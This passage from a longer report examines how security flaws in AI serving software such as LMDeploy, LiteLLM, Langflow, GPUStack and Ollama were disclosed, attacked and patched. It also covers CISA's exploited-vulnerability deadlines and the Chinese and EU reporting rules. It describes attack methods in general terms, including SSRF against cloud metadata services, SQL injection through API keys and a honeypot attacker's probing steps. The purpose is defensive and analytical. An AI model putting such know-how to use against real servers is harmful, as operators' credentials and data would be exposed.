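Another approach is to scan the internet for vulnerable machines and notify each network's owner. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, does this every day and sends free reports to network owners and national teams that have registered. Each warning concerns a particular machine, so the recipient doesn't need to know what Starlette is. The method suits servers that accept requests from anyone, as many Ollama servers do, because a scan can detect the problem directly. The Starlette flaw is harder to detect because a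 repaired server and a vulnerable one look the same from outside until somebody sends the malformed header, and a national team may hesitate to test a stranger's login check in that way. With the scanner at badhost.org, operators run the test themselves. OSTIF also had funding from Amazon Web Services to analyse affected projects and notify those exposed.

Some evidence suggests that direct contact works. In 2014 Durumeric and colleagues studied Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, and e-mailed the owners of networks that were still vulnerable. They contacted one group first and kept the other for comparison. Most of the first group still hadn't installed the fix, but about 40% had, compared with about 27% of the second group in the same period.

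No comparable measurement exists for Starlette. On 26 May, OSTIF complained of slow uptake, but that was only five days after the release and before most of the national notices. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, which shows that attackers could still find vulnerable servers but doesn't show how many operators had updated by then.

### China's 48-hour rule

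China regulates the earlier stage, before a flaw becomes public. Since September 2021, makers of network products, including software, have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. They must also inform users who need to update, including companies that build on the product. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, they must notify that supplier immediately. The last two duties would help in a case like Starlette, where the warning had to reach both the component's maintainers and the people who run vLLM.

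Critics abroad object that the ministry learns of a flaw before anyone can install a fix and can share the details with other state bodies. Under any government, a leak or misuse becomes more likely as more people know about an unpatched flaw.

The rule matters because several serving projects come from China, including LMDeploy, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and KTransformers, from a group at Tsinghua University. It is less clear how the rule applies to an open-source project with contributors in many countries than to a company selling a product.

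The regulation also generally bars people who find a flaw from publishing it before the maker has a fix, and it bars them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. A researcher in China could therefore have reported the Starlette flaw to Starlette and to vLLM. But if a project never answered, as happened with SGLang, reporting the flaw to CERT/CC would appear to break the rule.

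## LMDeploy: an attack twelve and a half hours after the advisory

In April 2026 someone tried to exploit a flaw in LMDeploy, the inference server from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's advisory database. The maintainers had put a fixed version on GitHub two weeks earlier, but it didn't reach PyPI, Python's public package registry, until two hours after the attack.

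### An image link that pointed inwards

LMDeploy can serve vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A user can send a picture as a link, and the server downloads it. Before version 0.12.3, the server didn't check where the link led, so a stranger could make it contact machines reachable only from the operator's network. This is a server-side request forgery (SSRF) vulnerability.

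The most valuable target is usually the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a rented machine temporary credentials for the operator's other cloud services. Machines that run vision models often have broad access to stored models and training data, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). The flaw's CVSS score of 7.5 reflects only the loss of confidentiality, but an attacker with stolen credentials might also be able to change or delete data.

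Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, which also reported SGLang's March flaws, found the LMDeploy flaw and demonstrated it on 4 February. GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026) reproduces the project's advisory, which lists every version before 0.12.3 as affected. According to the advisory, LMDeploy by default accepts connections from any network and requires no API key.

The Hacker News (2026) instead gave the affected versions as "0.12.0 and prior". The mistake may have started with the project, because imfht's *LMdeploy VL Module SSRF Vulnerability and Fix*, a machine-made copy of a GitHub advisory page, has the same limit. Version 0.12.0 came out on the day of Stepansky's test, so somebody probably entered the newest version Stepansky had tried. An operator running 0.12.1 or 0.12.2 could have read the news report and wrongly concluded they were safe.

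### Which warning came first

| Time (UTC, 2026) | Event | Relative to the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April, 03:36 | Version 0.12.3 appears on GitHub | 14 days before |
| 18 April, 15:09 | LMDeploy's maintainers publish the advisory on their own GitHub page | 84 hours before |
| 20 April, 20:29 | GitHub publishes the CVE record | 31 hours before |
| 21 April, 15:04 | GitHub adds the advisory to its main database | 12.5 hours before |
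| 22 April, 03:35 | Somebody attacks Sysdig's decoy | |
| 22 April, 05:36 | Version 0.12.3 appears on PyPI | 2 hours after |
| 13 July, 15:02 | The Python community's database lists the flaw | 82 days after |

Sysdig writes that the flaw got its CVE number after GitHub published the advisory on 21 April. But OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) shows that GitHub reserved the number on 23 March and published the CVE record more than 18 hours before adding the advisory to its database. The advisory on LMDeploy's own page, published on a Saturday, did precede the CVE record.

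For the next 53 hours, anyone could read a full description of the flaw, but a tool that searches by CVE number would have found nothing. Sysdig points out that advisories on individual projects' pages are hard to search, so people have to watch each project separately. An attacker interested in AI servers can do that for a few dozen projects. Operators can and should watch the few they run, because a CVE search can miss a warning for the first few days.

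Scanners that rely on CPE names need more than a published record, and they may have had nothing to match when the attack came. The record had only just reached the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) when OpenCVE copied it, and its status was still "Received". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33626* shows that it later got the CPE name `internlm:lmdeploy`, with the correct range of versions. Analysts had probably added the name by 23 April, when NVD's *CVE-2026-33626 Detail* was last changed. That was quick for a fairly small project, a week after NIST announced its cutback.

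### A fix that many operators couldn't install

The 8 April release notes, which NewReleases reproduces, gave operators little reason to hurry. They list the repair as one of 17 bug fixes, with the description "fix security issues".

Operators who wanted the update could not at first get it from PyPI in the usual way. According to a notice on LMDeploy's PyPI page, the project had used up its storage there and could not upload ready-built packages from version 0.12.2 onwards, so users had to download them from GitHub or build the program from source. PyPI's *Storage limits* sets a default of 10 GB per project. The eight files for version 0.12.3 total about 675 MB, so fewer than 15 releases of that size would fit. ecosyste.ms dates the eventual upload to 05:36 on 22 April.

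The missing package probably also weakened the automatic alerts. The machine-readable part of GitHub's database entry lists 0.12.2 as the last affected version but lists no fixed version, most likely because PyPI didn't have 0.12.3 yet. Dependabot could warn a developer on 21 April but would have had no safe version to propose. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), the Python community's entry, also lists no fixed version, although by July the fixed version had been on PyPI for almost three months.

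### Eight minutes on a decoy

Sysdig, which sells attack-detection software, set up a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy as a honeypot shortly after the advisory appeared. The attacker sent it ten requests in about eight and a half minutes, all from a Hong Kong address that may have belonged to a rented machine or a relay.

The attacker first tried to get the cloud credentials, then looked for Redis, a data store that often runs beside AI servers. The attacker next tested whether the server could contact the internet, looked through its list of available functions, and tried one that disconnects parts of a deployment spread across several machines. In the last three requests, the attacker looked for a second web service, a MySQL database and an ordinary website on the same machine.

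The last three requests were sent within 36 seconds, 17 to 19 seconds apart. Sysdig takes this as a sign of a script, but the gaps are long for a script and about right for a person editing an address by hand.

The session shows that somebody was trying to break into LMDeploy servers, but not that they succeeded anywhere. No operator has publicly reported a theft through this flaw, and the decoy held nothing real to steal. The decoy was less than a day old and had no users, so whoever found it had probably searched the internet for LMDeploy servers. Real operators may well have received the same requests.

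The figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes depends on the starting point. The attack came three and a half days after the advisory on LMDeploy's own page and two weeks after the release of the fix. The true interval could also be shorter than any of these, because Sysdig had no LMDeploy decoy running before 21 April and couldn't have seen an earlier attack.

### Is AI software attacked faster?

Sysdig describes this as part of a six-month pattern in which attackers exploit AI servers, gateways and agent tools within hours of an advisory. It gives marimo, a program for writing Python notebooks, as another example, and attackers also targeted the AI tools LiteLLM and Langflow in 2026. Security companies have good reason to write about the fast cases and don't write posts about flaws that nobody attacks, so these examples can't show how quickly attackers exploit a typical flaw in AI software.

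VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), which covers all kinds of software, counted 884 flaws with first evidence of attacks in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE record came out, up from 23.6% in 2024. For the first half of 2026 the share was 23.43% of 495 flaws, according to ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026*. The LMDeploy attack came 31 hours after the CVE record, later than the attacks on nearly a quarter of these flaws, so by this measure it wasn't exceptionally fast.

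The attack still came far sooner than the median time from CVE record to known exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck's figure for that median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but the increase in new records could explain part of the drop. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that CVE volume grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. When there are many more new flaws to attack, the typical exploited flaw will be younger even if attackers work no faster.

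Rapid7 also reports a shorter median time for 2025 until CISA lists a flaw as exploited, but that listing can come long after the first attack. Rapid7's count of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks is more useful, and it rose from 71 to 146 in a year.

Other AI flaws took much longer to reach CISA's list. The agency added the Starlette flaw 104 days after the project's advisory. It took nearly nine months after the fix to add the Ray flaw that malicious web pages could exploit. As of June 2026, no vLLM flaw was on the list. So the available data doesn't show that attackers exploit AI software faster than other software. Settling the question would require comparing every AI flaw published in a period, including those nobody attacked, with similar flaws in other software.

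The LMDeploy case is better evidence that obscurity no longer protects a project. LMDeploy had about 7,800 stars on GitHub, roughly a tenth as many as vLLM or Ollama by Sysdig's comparison, and somebody still looked for its servers within a day. VulnCheck also describes AI products as a new target, but it names model-building tools, workload-scaling platforms, gateways, agents and workflow automation, not inference servers.

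### What faster patching would have achieved

A simple calculation shows how little patching can do in the first half-day. Suppose the number of vulnerable servers halves every *h* days after an advisory. After *t* days, the share still vulnerable is:

2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 30 days, the share of servers still open to an attacker after half a day is 2^(−0.5/30), or about 98.9%. If operators worked ten times faster, with a half-life of 3 days, the share would be 2^(−0.5/3), or about 89.1%.

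| Time after the advisory | Still vulnerable, 30-day half-life | Still vulnerable, 3-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 98.9% | 89.1% |
| 7 days | 85.1% | 19.8% |
| 30 days | 50% | 0.1% |

The 30-day figure for LMDeploy's operators is assumed rather than measured, but it is realistic. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reports that the median time to patch in Verizon's annual data breach study had risen from 32 days. For LMDeploy, even 98.9% is probably too low, because operators who relied on PyPI had no fix to install.

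Faster patching makes a big difference against attackers who come later. After a week, about 20% of the faster operators' servers are still vulnerable, compared with 85% of the slower operators'. But to close 90% of servers within half a day, operators would need a half-life of about 3.6 hours, including nights and weekends. Few could restart their inference servers that quickly, so patching can't be their only defence.

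The other defences have to be in place before anyone hears of the flaw. Sysdig recommends setting Amazon's cloud metadata service to require a session token, which an attacker can't obtain through this kind of flaw. It also advises operators to let an inference server contact only the places it needs, such as the storage that holds its models. Internal databases should require a password even from machines on the same network. If an operator can't update, a proxy can remove image links from requests.

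These measures also protect against mistakes in the repair, and LMDeploy's repair had one. The new check covered only the address in the user's link, so an outside website could still redirect the server to an internal address. The repair suggested in the original advisory had the same gap. OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* lists versions up to 0.14.0 as affected, so an operator who had promptly installed 0.12.3 was still exposed to much the same attack unless they had also restricted the server's outgoing connections.

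George Chen reported the second flaw privately on 12 June and published it on 18 July, after 36 days without a reply. The maintainers added a fix to the code two days later, but it wasn't in a numbered release when OX Security wrote about the flaw. Later releases presumably contain it. OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026) dates the CVE record to 21 July. The quick response after publication suggests that the maintainers hadn't read the private report, just as SGLang's maintainers probably hadn't read theirs.

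### How much an advisory should reveal

LMDeploy's April advisory named the faulty file and function, quoted the code and explained the missing check. Sysdig argues that an advisory this specific is "effectively an input prompt" for an AI model to write an attack. It reports that no public attack code existed on GitHub when the attack began.

That is hard to reconcile with the advisory, which was on GitHub and contained a complete example of a malicious request. NVD labels its link to the advisory "Exploit". The attacker's first request used the same model name and target as the example, so the attacker probably copied it from the advisory. Sysdig offers no evidence that the attacker used AI, and that request didn't require it. The case supports the argument that detail in advisories helps attackers, but it provides little evidence about whether AI has made the problem worse.

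Defenders need much of the same detail. From the advisory, an operator could learn that the flaw was in the code for loading images, that a missing API key increased the danger, and that requests from the server to internal addresses were a sign of attack. Sysdig's own advice to remove image links at a proxy depends on knowing how the attack gets in. Too little detail can also hurt defenders. For example, GitHub's record for one vLLM flaw omitted the names of the two affected models.

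AI also makes withholding details less effective, at least for open-source software. Anyone can compare version 0.12.2 with 0.12.3 and find the new address check, and a capable model can now do most of that work. Leaving the explanation out of the advisory would slow an attacker with such a model only a little, and it would do more harm to operators who have no time to study code changes.

The example request is harder to justify than the rest. It saved the attacker some work, and most operators didn't need it to protect themselves. For those who want to test their own servers, a project can offer a harmless test instead, as the finders of the Starlette flaw did with their online scanner.

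### Delayed details and early notice

One proposal is to publish the fixed version and severity at once and hold back the technical details. Google's Project Zero does this for 30 days after a timely patch. On the assumptions above, a 30-day delay would let half of the slower operators and nearly all of the faster ones update before the details came out. The objection is that attackers can still work out the vulnerability from the public fix, while operators who can't update yet don't know which feature to switch off.

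LMDeploy had an unplanned delay of this kind. The fix became public with the 8 April release, ten days before the explanation did. If operators had started updating at the release, about 72% of servers would still have been vulnerable when the attack came two weeks later, assuming a 30-day half-life, or about 4% assuming a 3-day half-life. But few operators would have updated early, because the release notes gave them no reason to hurry and the PyPI package didn't exist.

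The other proposal is to tell operators before publication, as vLLM does for a small group. A group wide enough to include small operators makes leaks more likely. Open-source maintainers also don't know who most of their operators are, because people can download the software without registering. Someone would have to run the scheme too, but ecosyste.ms found no security policy among LMDeploy's files in April, and the project left Chen's report unanswered in June.

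A project could instead announce publicly that a serious security update will come out on a certain day, without describing the flaw. Every operator could then have someone available. Attackers would also know when to watch, and in an open-source project they might find the fix in the code before the release.

LMDeploy's maintainers had the simpler option in April of holding the advisory for four more days, until the fixed version was on PyPI. Attackers could have studied the fix during that time, but they had already had ten days to do so.

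## LiteLLM and Langflow: government deadlines for patching and reporting

LMDeploy's operators could choose how quickly to install the fix, but once CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, US federal agencies must act by the date given in the entry. The AI products with the most entries, LiteLLM and Langflow, are separate programs that run alongside inference servers and store the keys used to access them.

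### How a flaw gets into the catalog

Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the binding operational directive that created the catalog in 2021, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy, such as an update, to be listed. The evidence comes from security companies, other governments, CISA's own investigations and paid services that collect data from decoys. CISA says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of learning of an attack, but it leaves a flaw out if it doubts the report.

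The deadlines bind civilian agencies of the executive branch and cover systems that outside companies host for them. National security systems are exempt. Private companies don't have to meet the deadlines, but CISA recommends that everyone use the catalog, and many commercial scanners flag the vulnerabilities it lists.

A CISA entry also prompts warnings from agencies in other countries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026) came out the day after CISA listed a Langflow flaw on 7 July, and its *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) came out on the same day as the entry it reports. Both are only a few lines long. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency response team, passed on a June entry in *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*.

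Tenable, citing Verizon's annual study, reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalog's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

### LiteLLM: twelve days from the first attack to the entry

Companies put LiteLLM between their applications and the models they use. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, this lets them manage keys and costs in one place and switch providers without rewriting code. LiteLLM's database can therefore contain the keys to a company's accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Langflow is a tool for building AI workflows that connect models to databases and business systems, so it needs credentials for those too.

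CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw in the code LiteLLM uses to check a caller's key. LiteLLM inserted whatever the caller sent into a database query, so a specially written key could change the query. Someone without an account could use the flaw to read the database and possibly alter it. GitHub rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

| Time (UTC, 2026) | Event | Relative to the first attempt |
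|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM's maintainers publish the advisory, with a fix already out | 5 days before |
| 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub adds the advisory to its main database | 36 hours before |
| 25 April, 05:04 | GitHub reserves the CVE number | 23 hours before |
| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig sees the first attempt | |
| 27 April | Sysdig publishes its report | 1 day after |
| 30 April | Thailand's national team warns of attacks | 4 days after |
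| 8 May, 03:38 | GitHub publishes the CVE record, and CISA adds the flaw to the catalog that day | 12 days after |
| 11 May | Federal deadline | 15 days after |

The attack times come from Sysdig's report, *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026). MITRE's official record, *LiteLLM* (2026), gives the dates of the CVE number and the catalog entry, and NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* gives the deadline.

As with LMDeploy, Sysdig measures the time to attack from when GitHub's main database lists the flaw. The attack began five days and seven hours after the advisory appeared on LiteLLM's own page. The attacker immediately targeted the three database tables that hold the most valuable secrets, sending 17 queries in 21 minutes. Clark saw no sign that anyone used a stolen key afterwards, so only attempted thefts are known from the 12 days before CISA's entry.

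CISA could apparently have acted sooner. The flaw had a CVE number from 25 April, Sysdig used that number in its report two days later, and a fix was available. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) warned readers eight days before CISA listed the flaw, relying on Sysdig's report. CISA's entry and the CVE record appeared on the same day, which suggests that CISA was waiting for GitHub to publish the record, though it may also have wanted better evidence than failed attempts. GitHub published the record 17 days after the advisory. Red Hat also heard of the flaw late, on 29 April, according to its addition to the record. It lists the products it checked as unaffected.

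The maintainers handled their part fairly well. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Update* that the report came through their bug bounty program and that they released the fix before the advisory. They don't give the release date, but LiteLLM's changelog for version 1.83.7 includes work dated 11 April, so the release probably came out between then and 20 April.

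That list has more than 70 items and wouldn't have alarmed many operators. The item that looks like the fix reads "use parameterized query for combined_view token lookup". An attacker, or a programmer who knows about SQL injection, would recognise what that means. Another item blocks "arbitrary command execution" through MCP, a protocol that lets models use outside tools. It may be the fix for CVE-2026-42271, a command-injection flaw that entered the catalog on 8 June, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*. If so, an agency that installed 1.83.7 in May was already protected against that flaw.

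Installing the update also did not disable keys that had already been stolen. The catalog's instructions for LiteLLM only required agencies to apply the maker's mitigations or stop using the product. Dholakia and Jaffer recommend searching the database's query history for signs of an attack if the server was reachable from an untrusted network. Clark advises operators of internet-facing servers to replace every key stored there, even without proof of theft. Clark's advice takes more work but is safer, because query histories are often incomplete.

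### From two weeks to three days

CISA's deadlines have tightened, from 14 days for one Langflow flaw to three for another. CISA added CVE-2026-33017 to its catalog on 25 March 2026 and gave agencies until 8 April, according to a copy of the catalog's data in thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability*. It added CVE-2026-9198 on 4 August and gave them until 7 August. Both flaws score 9.8, and attackers can exploit either without logging in.

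Between the two entries, on 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaces the system under Directive 22-01. The older directive gave agencies two weeks by default to fix recent flaws, but CISA could shorten the deadline in cases of grave risk, as it evidently did in May when it gave them three days for LiteLLM. The new directive makes short deadlines routine for the worst combinations of risk factors and lets agencies delay fixing less important flaws.

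The deadline now depends on four questions. Is the flaw in the catalog? Can strangers reach the machine from a public network? Can attackers automate the whole attack? Does it give them partial or total control? CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all 16 combinations, which fit into eight rows:

| In the catalog | Machine exposed | Attack automatable | Deadline, partial control | Deadline, total control |
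|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

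CISA assesses the flaw, and the agency has to work out whether its own machine is exposed. For LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42208, CISA judges that attackers can automate the attack and gain total control. Since the flaw is in the catalog, an agency would have three days to patch under the new rules, whether or not its server was publicly reachable. It would also have to check whether anyone had broken in before the update, which partly addresses the problem of stolen keys.

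The catalog matters less than it used to for exposed machines. Under the new directive, an internet-facing LiteLLM server would have had the same three-day deadline even if nobody had reported an attack. That suits inference servers, because attacks on them are rarely reported. But CISA's assessment still depends on a CVE record. Its assessment of the LiteLLM flaw is dated 8 May, the day the record was published, so the directive would probably not have made any agency act sooner.

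An agency also probably couldn't meet a three-day deadline for a flaw with no patch, such as those CERT/CC published in SGLang. The old directive required agencies to take a machine off their network if they couldn't apply the remedy for a listed flaw in time. Isolating an SGLang server would at least stop attacks from outside.

Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The directive doesn't apply to contractors directly, but CISA told agencies to review the contracts of those who run or support their systems. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. Some reporting has confused the new directive with the old one. *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able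 N-central flaws* (Paganini, 2026) gives the three-day deadline of 7 August but attributes it to the old directive.

### AI software in the catalog

The table lists AI-related entries from May 2025 to November 2026. It includes Starlette and Kestra, a workflow platform, because AI systems often use them.

| Software | Flaw | Added | Federal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 |
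| Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | 8 April |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | 8 May | 11 May |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | 8 June | 22 June |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July | |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August | 7 August |
| Ray | CVE-2025-62593 | 17 August | |
| MLflow | CVE-2026-64849 | 19 August | Two weeks |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-59822 | 2 September | 16 September |
| Starlette | CVE-2026-48710 | 2 September | 16 September |
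| Kestra | CVE-2026-49869 | 2 September | 5 September |
| GPUStack | CVE-2026-102895 | 9 November | 12 November |
| MONAI Label | CVE-2026-133968 | 23 November | 26 November |

The dates for the first Langflow flaw are from thrunt's *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability*. The list isn't complete. Security Arsenal's *Langflow Critical RCE* (2026) describes another Langflow entry, from 21 July, though it mistakes the entry for a new directive.

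*CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) lists the September entries. Starlette's two-week deadline fits the decision table if CISA assumed an exposed machine and judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack and would gain only partial control. CISA would have been judging Starlette in general, not vLLM.

CISA lists flaws at very different points in their history. For MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments, the security company watchTowr told SecurityWeek that attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. The attackers sought cloud credentials from the metadata service, as in the LMDeploy attack. For Langflow's CVE-2026-9198, Field Effect reports that IBM, which publishes Langflow's advisories, disclosed the flaw on 2 July, 33 days before CISA listed it.

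GPUStack took even longer. It manages a company's graphics processors and runs models on them, which makes it the closest in the table to an inference server. Before version 2.2.0, it treated any request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. Many operators put a reverse proxy on that machine. This kind of proxy protected vLLM from the Starlette flaw, but it made every visitor to GPUStack look local and so gave them administrator access.

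Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) counts 101 days from the project's advisory on 31 July to the catalog entry. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026) confirms the deadline of 12 November, so agencies that had ignored the advisory until the flaw was listed had three days to act. The flaw may have lacked a CVE number for much of the time before the listing. Its number is close to those published in early October, such as LMCache's CVE-2026-105192, but this is only a hint because numbering authorities reserve numbers in blocks. The flaw couldn't have entered the catalog without a number. Suriq recommends version 2.2.2 because a second flaw affects the login of earlier versions.

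With MONAI Label, the entry came almost too soon for operators to act on it properly. Hospitals and researchers use this server to mark up medical images with the help of AI models. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) gives these dates:

- 19 October: the maintainers add the fix to the public code
- 18 November: they publish the advisory
- 22 November: they release the fixed version, 0.8.6
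- 23 November: CISA adds the flaw to the catalog
- 25 November: the maintainers release 0.8.8, which closes two more critical flaws
- 26 November: the federal deadline, which was Thanksgiving Day

An attacker could have studied the fix for a month before the advisory, and operators had no release to install until four days after it. An agency that updated to 0.8.6 on the day of the catalog entry met its deadline, but its server needed another critical update two days later. According to the project's documentation, the server isn't meant to be exposed to the internet. Ray and llama.cpp have similar warnings, and the catalog entry suggests that some operators didn't follow this one either.

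### What a missing entry means

By Radical Notion's count, CISA had listed no vLLM flaw in its catalog by June 2026. Reports on later additions don't mention one for vLLM, SGLang, Ollama or NVIDIA's Triton, but they cover individual additions rather than the whole catalog, so an operator should still search it. The operator should also search for components, because each entry names one vendor and product. A search for vLLM won't find the entry for Starlette, one of its components.

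One explanation is that attackers prefer targets other than inference servers. A gateway such as LiteLLM stores keys to many paid accounts in one database and is often exposed to the internet. An inference server may hold few credentials and sit behind the gateway. If so, the catalog reflects what attackers are doing, and an agency with limited staff is right to patch LiteLLM before vLLM.

The LMDeploy case suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The flaw had a CVE number, a fix and a recorded attack, yet no LMDeploy entry appears in the reports on the catalog. CISA may have wanted evidence from a real victim, or nobody may have submitted the case. CISA may also have judged the software too rare in government to matter, though rarity isn't one of its three conditions.

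Which flaws CISA lists probably depends a great deal on where companies look for attacks. CISA added the September entries a week after Microsoft described break-ins at LiteLLM and Kestra servers, and six days after Wiz published 90 days of data from AI decoys. Companies with many customers or many sensors had therefore already looked for attacks on this kind of software. A decoy that imitates only LiteLLM can't show whether anyone is attacking SGLang. Theft of computing power is also hard to notice on an inference server, because an attacker sending prompts looks much like any other user.

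The Ray entry shows how long this can take. GajShield reports that the security company Bitsight saw a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, try to exploit CVE-2025-62593 on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE record was published. CISA added the flaw to its catalog 266 days later, and an operator who used the catalog alone would have had no warning until then. The delay may have been reasonable, because the botnet's attack apparently contained a mistake that made it harmless, and a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a break-in.

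CISA also requires a clear remedy, so a flaw without a patch may not qualify even if attackers are exploiting it. This requirement could have excluded SGLang's unpatched flaws and, until Anyscale added a login, the disputed Ray flaw.

A catalog entry is therefore a good reason to act quickly, but operators shouldn't wait for one. Clark argues that they should treat critical advisories that exist only on GitHub as urgently as catalog entries. A large company couldn't do this for thousands of programs, but one team can do it for the few AI servers and gateways it runs.

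### Europe puts the duty on the maker

The US directives set patching deadlines for software users but place no requirements on developers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, instead sets reporting deadlines for manufacturers. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to the EU agency ENISA. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the attacks, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These duties start on 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of the Act's other requirements.

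The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. The regulation does not set a deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is slow, the response team can inform users itself.

Unlike a KEV entry, a report under Article 14 doesn't require a CVE number or a patch. A company whose product had an exploited flaw and no fix, as might have happened with SGLang, would still have to report it, without waiting for GitHub to publish a record.

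The duty might have produced an earlier warning about LiteLLM. LiteLLM's maker sells an enterprise edition, so it would probably count as a manufacturer if it has customers in the EU. If the duty had applied in April and the company had read Sysdig's report the day it came out, its early warning would have been due on 28 April, ten days before CISA's entry. But the regulation's definition covers only flaws that a malicious actor has exploited in a system without the owner's permission. Clark saw attempts but no confirmed break-in, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report. CISA's evidence standard was loose enough for the agency to list the flaw eventually.

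The rules for free software are more complicated because the regulation covers products supplied as part of a business. vLLM is free and hosted by the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Nobody sells vLLM itself, so its volunteers aren't manufacturers under the regulation. Red Hat sells a product that contains vLLM, and it has to report exploited flaws in that product even if they are in vLLM's code. Red Hat's customers should then hear about the attack, but someone who installed vLLM from the Python registry has no comparable right to be told.

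The PyTorch Foundation is probably an "open-source software steward", the regulation's term for an organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Article 24 requires stewards to report exploited flaws to the authorities to the extent that they help develop the software. Stewards don't have to tell users about those flaws, only about serious incidents on the systems they provide for developers, such as a break-in at a build server. Authorities can't fine stewards. Article 24 isn't among the provisions that start early, so on a plain reading stewards don't have to report anything until 11 December 2027.

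Hugging Face is harder to classify. The company gives away software such as its inference server, Text Generation Inference, and sells hosting and subscriptions. The regulation's introduction treats free software as commercial if its maker uses it as a platform to earn money from other services. It is debatable whether Hugging Face uses its free inference server this way, and a court or regulator may have to decide. Hosting other people's models and code on an open site doesn't by itself make Hugging Face responsible for them as a manufacturer.

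Outsiders will learn little in the first months about whether the duty works. The reports go to the authorities confidentially, and ENISA has two years from the start to produce its first study of trends, so it may not appear before September 2028. ENISA also keeps a public list of exploited flaws, but 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* notes that ENISA doesn't publish a history of changes, so later readers can't easily see when a flaw was added. Individual advisories may be more informative. GPUStack's advisory mentions an attack on a server running version 2.1.1, the kind of information Article 14 is supposed to get to users, but it doesn't show whether the law influenced that disclosure.

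## Ollama: servers whose operators may receive no warning

Deadlines and reporting duties help only if someone has the job of installing updates, and many Ollama servers have no such person. Ollama is a free program that downloads open AI models and runs them on the user's own computer. A student can install it on a laptop, or an office team can install it on a spare machine with a good graphics card, without telling anyone who keeps an inventory. Cyera, the security company that found one of the program's worst flaws, reports in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the container image alone has been downloaded over 100 million times.

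Nobody has surveyed these operators, but their networks give some idea of who they are. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys, found that 56% of the Ollama servers open to the internet were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. A second classification put 32% on telecom and residential networks and another 32% with the largest cloud companies. The two classifications don't match well, but under either, a large share of the servers is probably in homes and small offices.

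Linux distributions do little to warn Ollama operators. Debian's *CVE-2026-5757* lists Ollama only as a package that someone intends to make, so Debian's security updates don't cover it. Fedora does package Ollama, but its ticket for the flaw Cyera found, *CVE-2026-7482 ollama* (Keshri, 2026), came 77 days after the fix.

### How a local server ends up on the internet

An ordinary installation of Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Wiz's *Probllama* explained in 2024 that only the container image listens on every network by default, although Cyera states that Ollama in general does.

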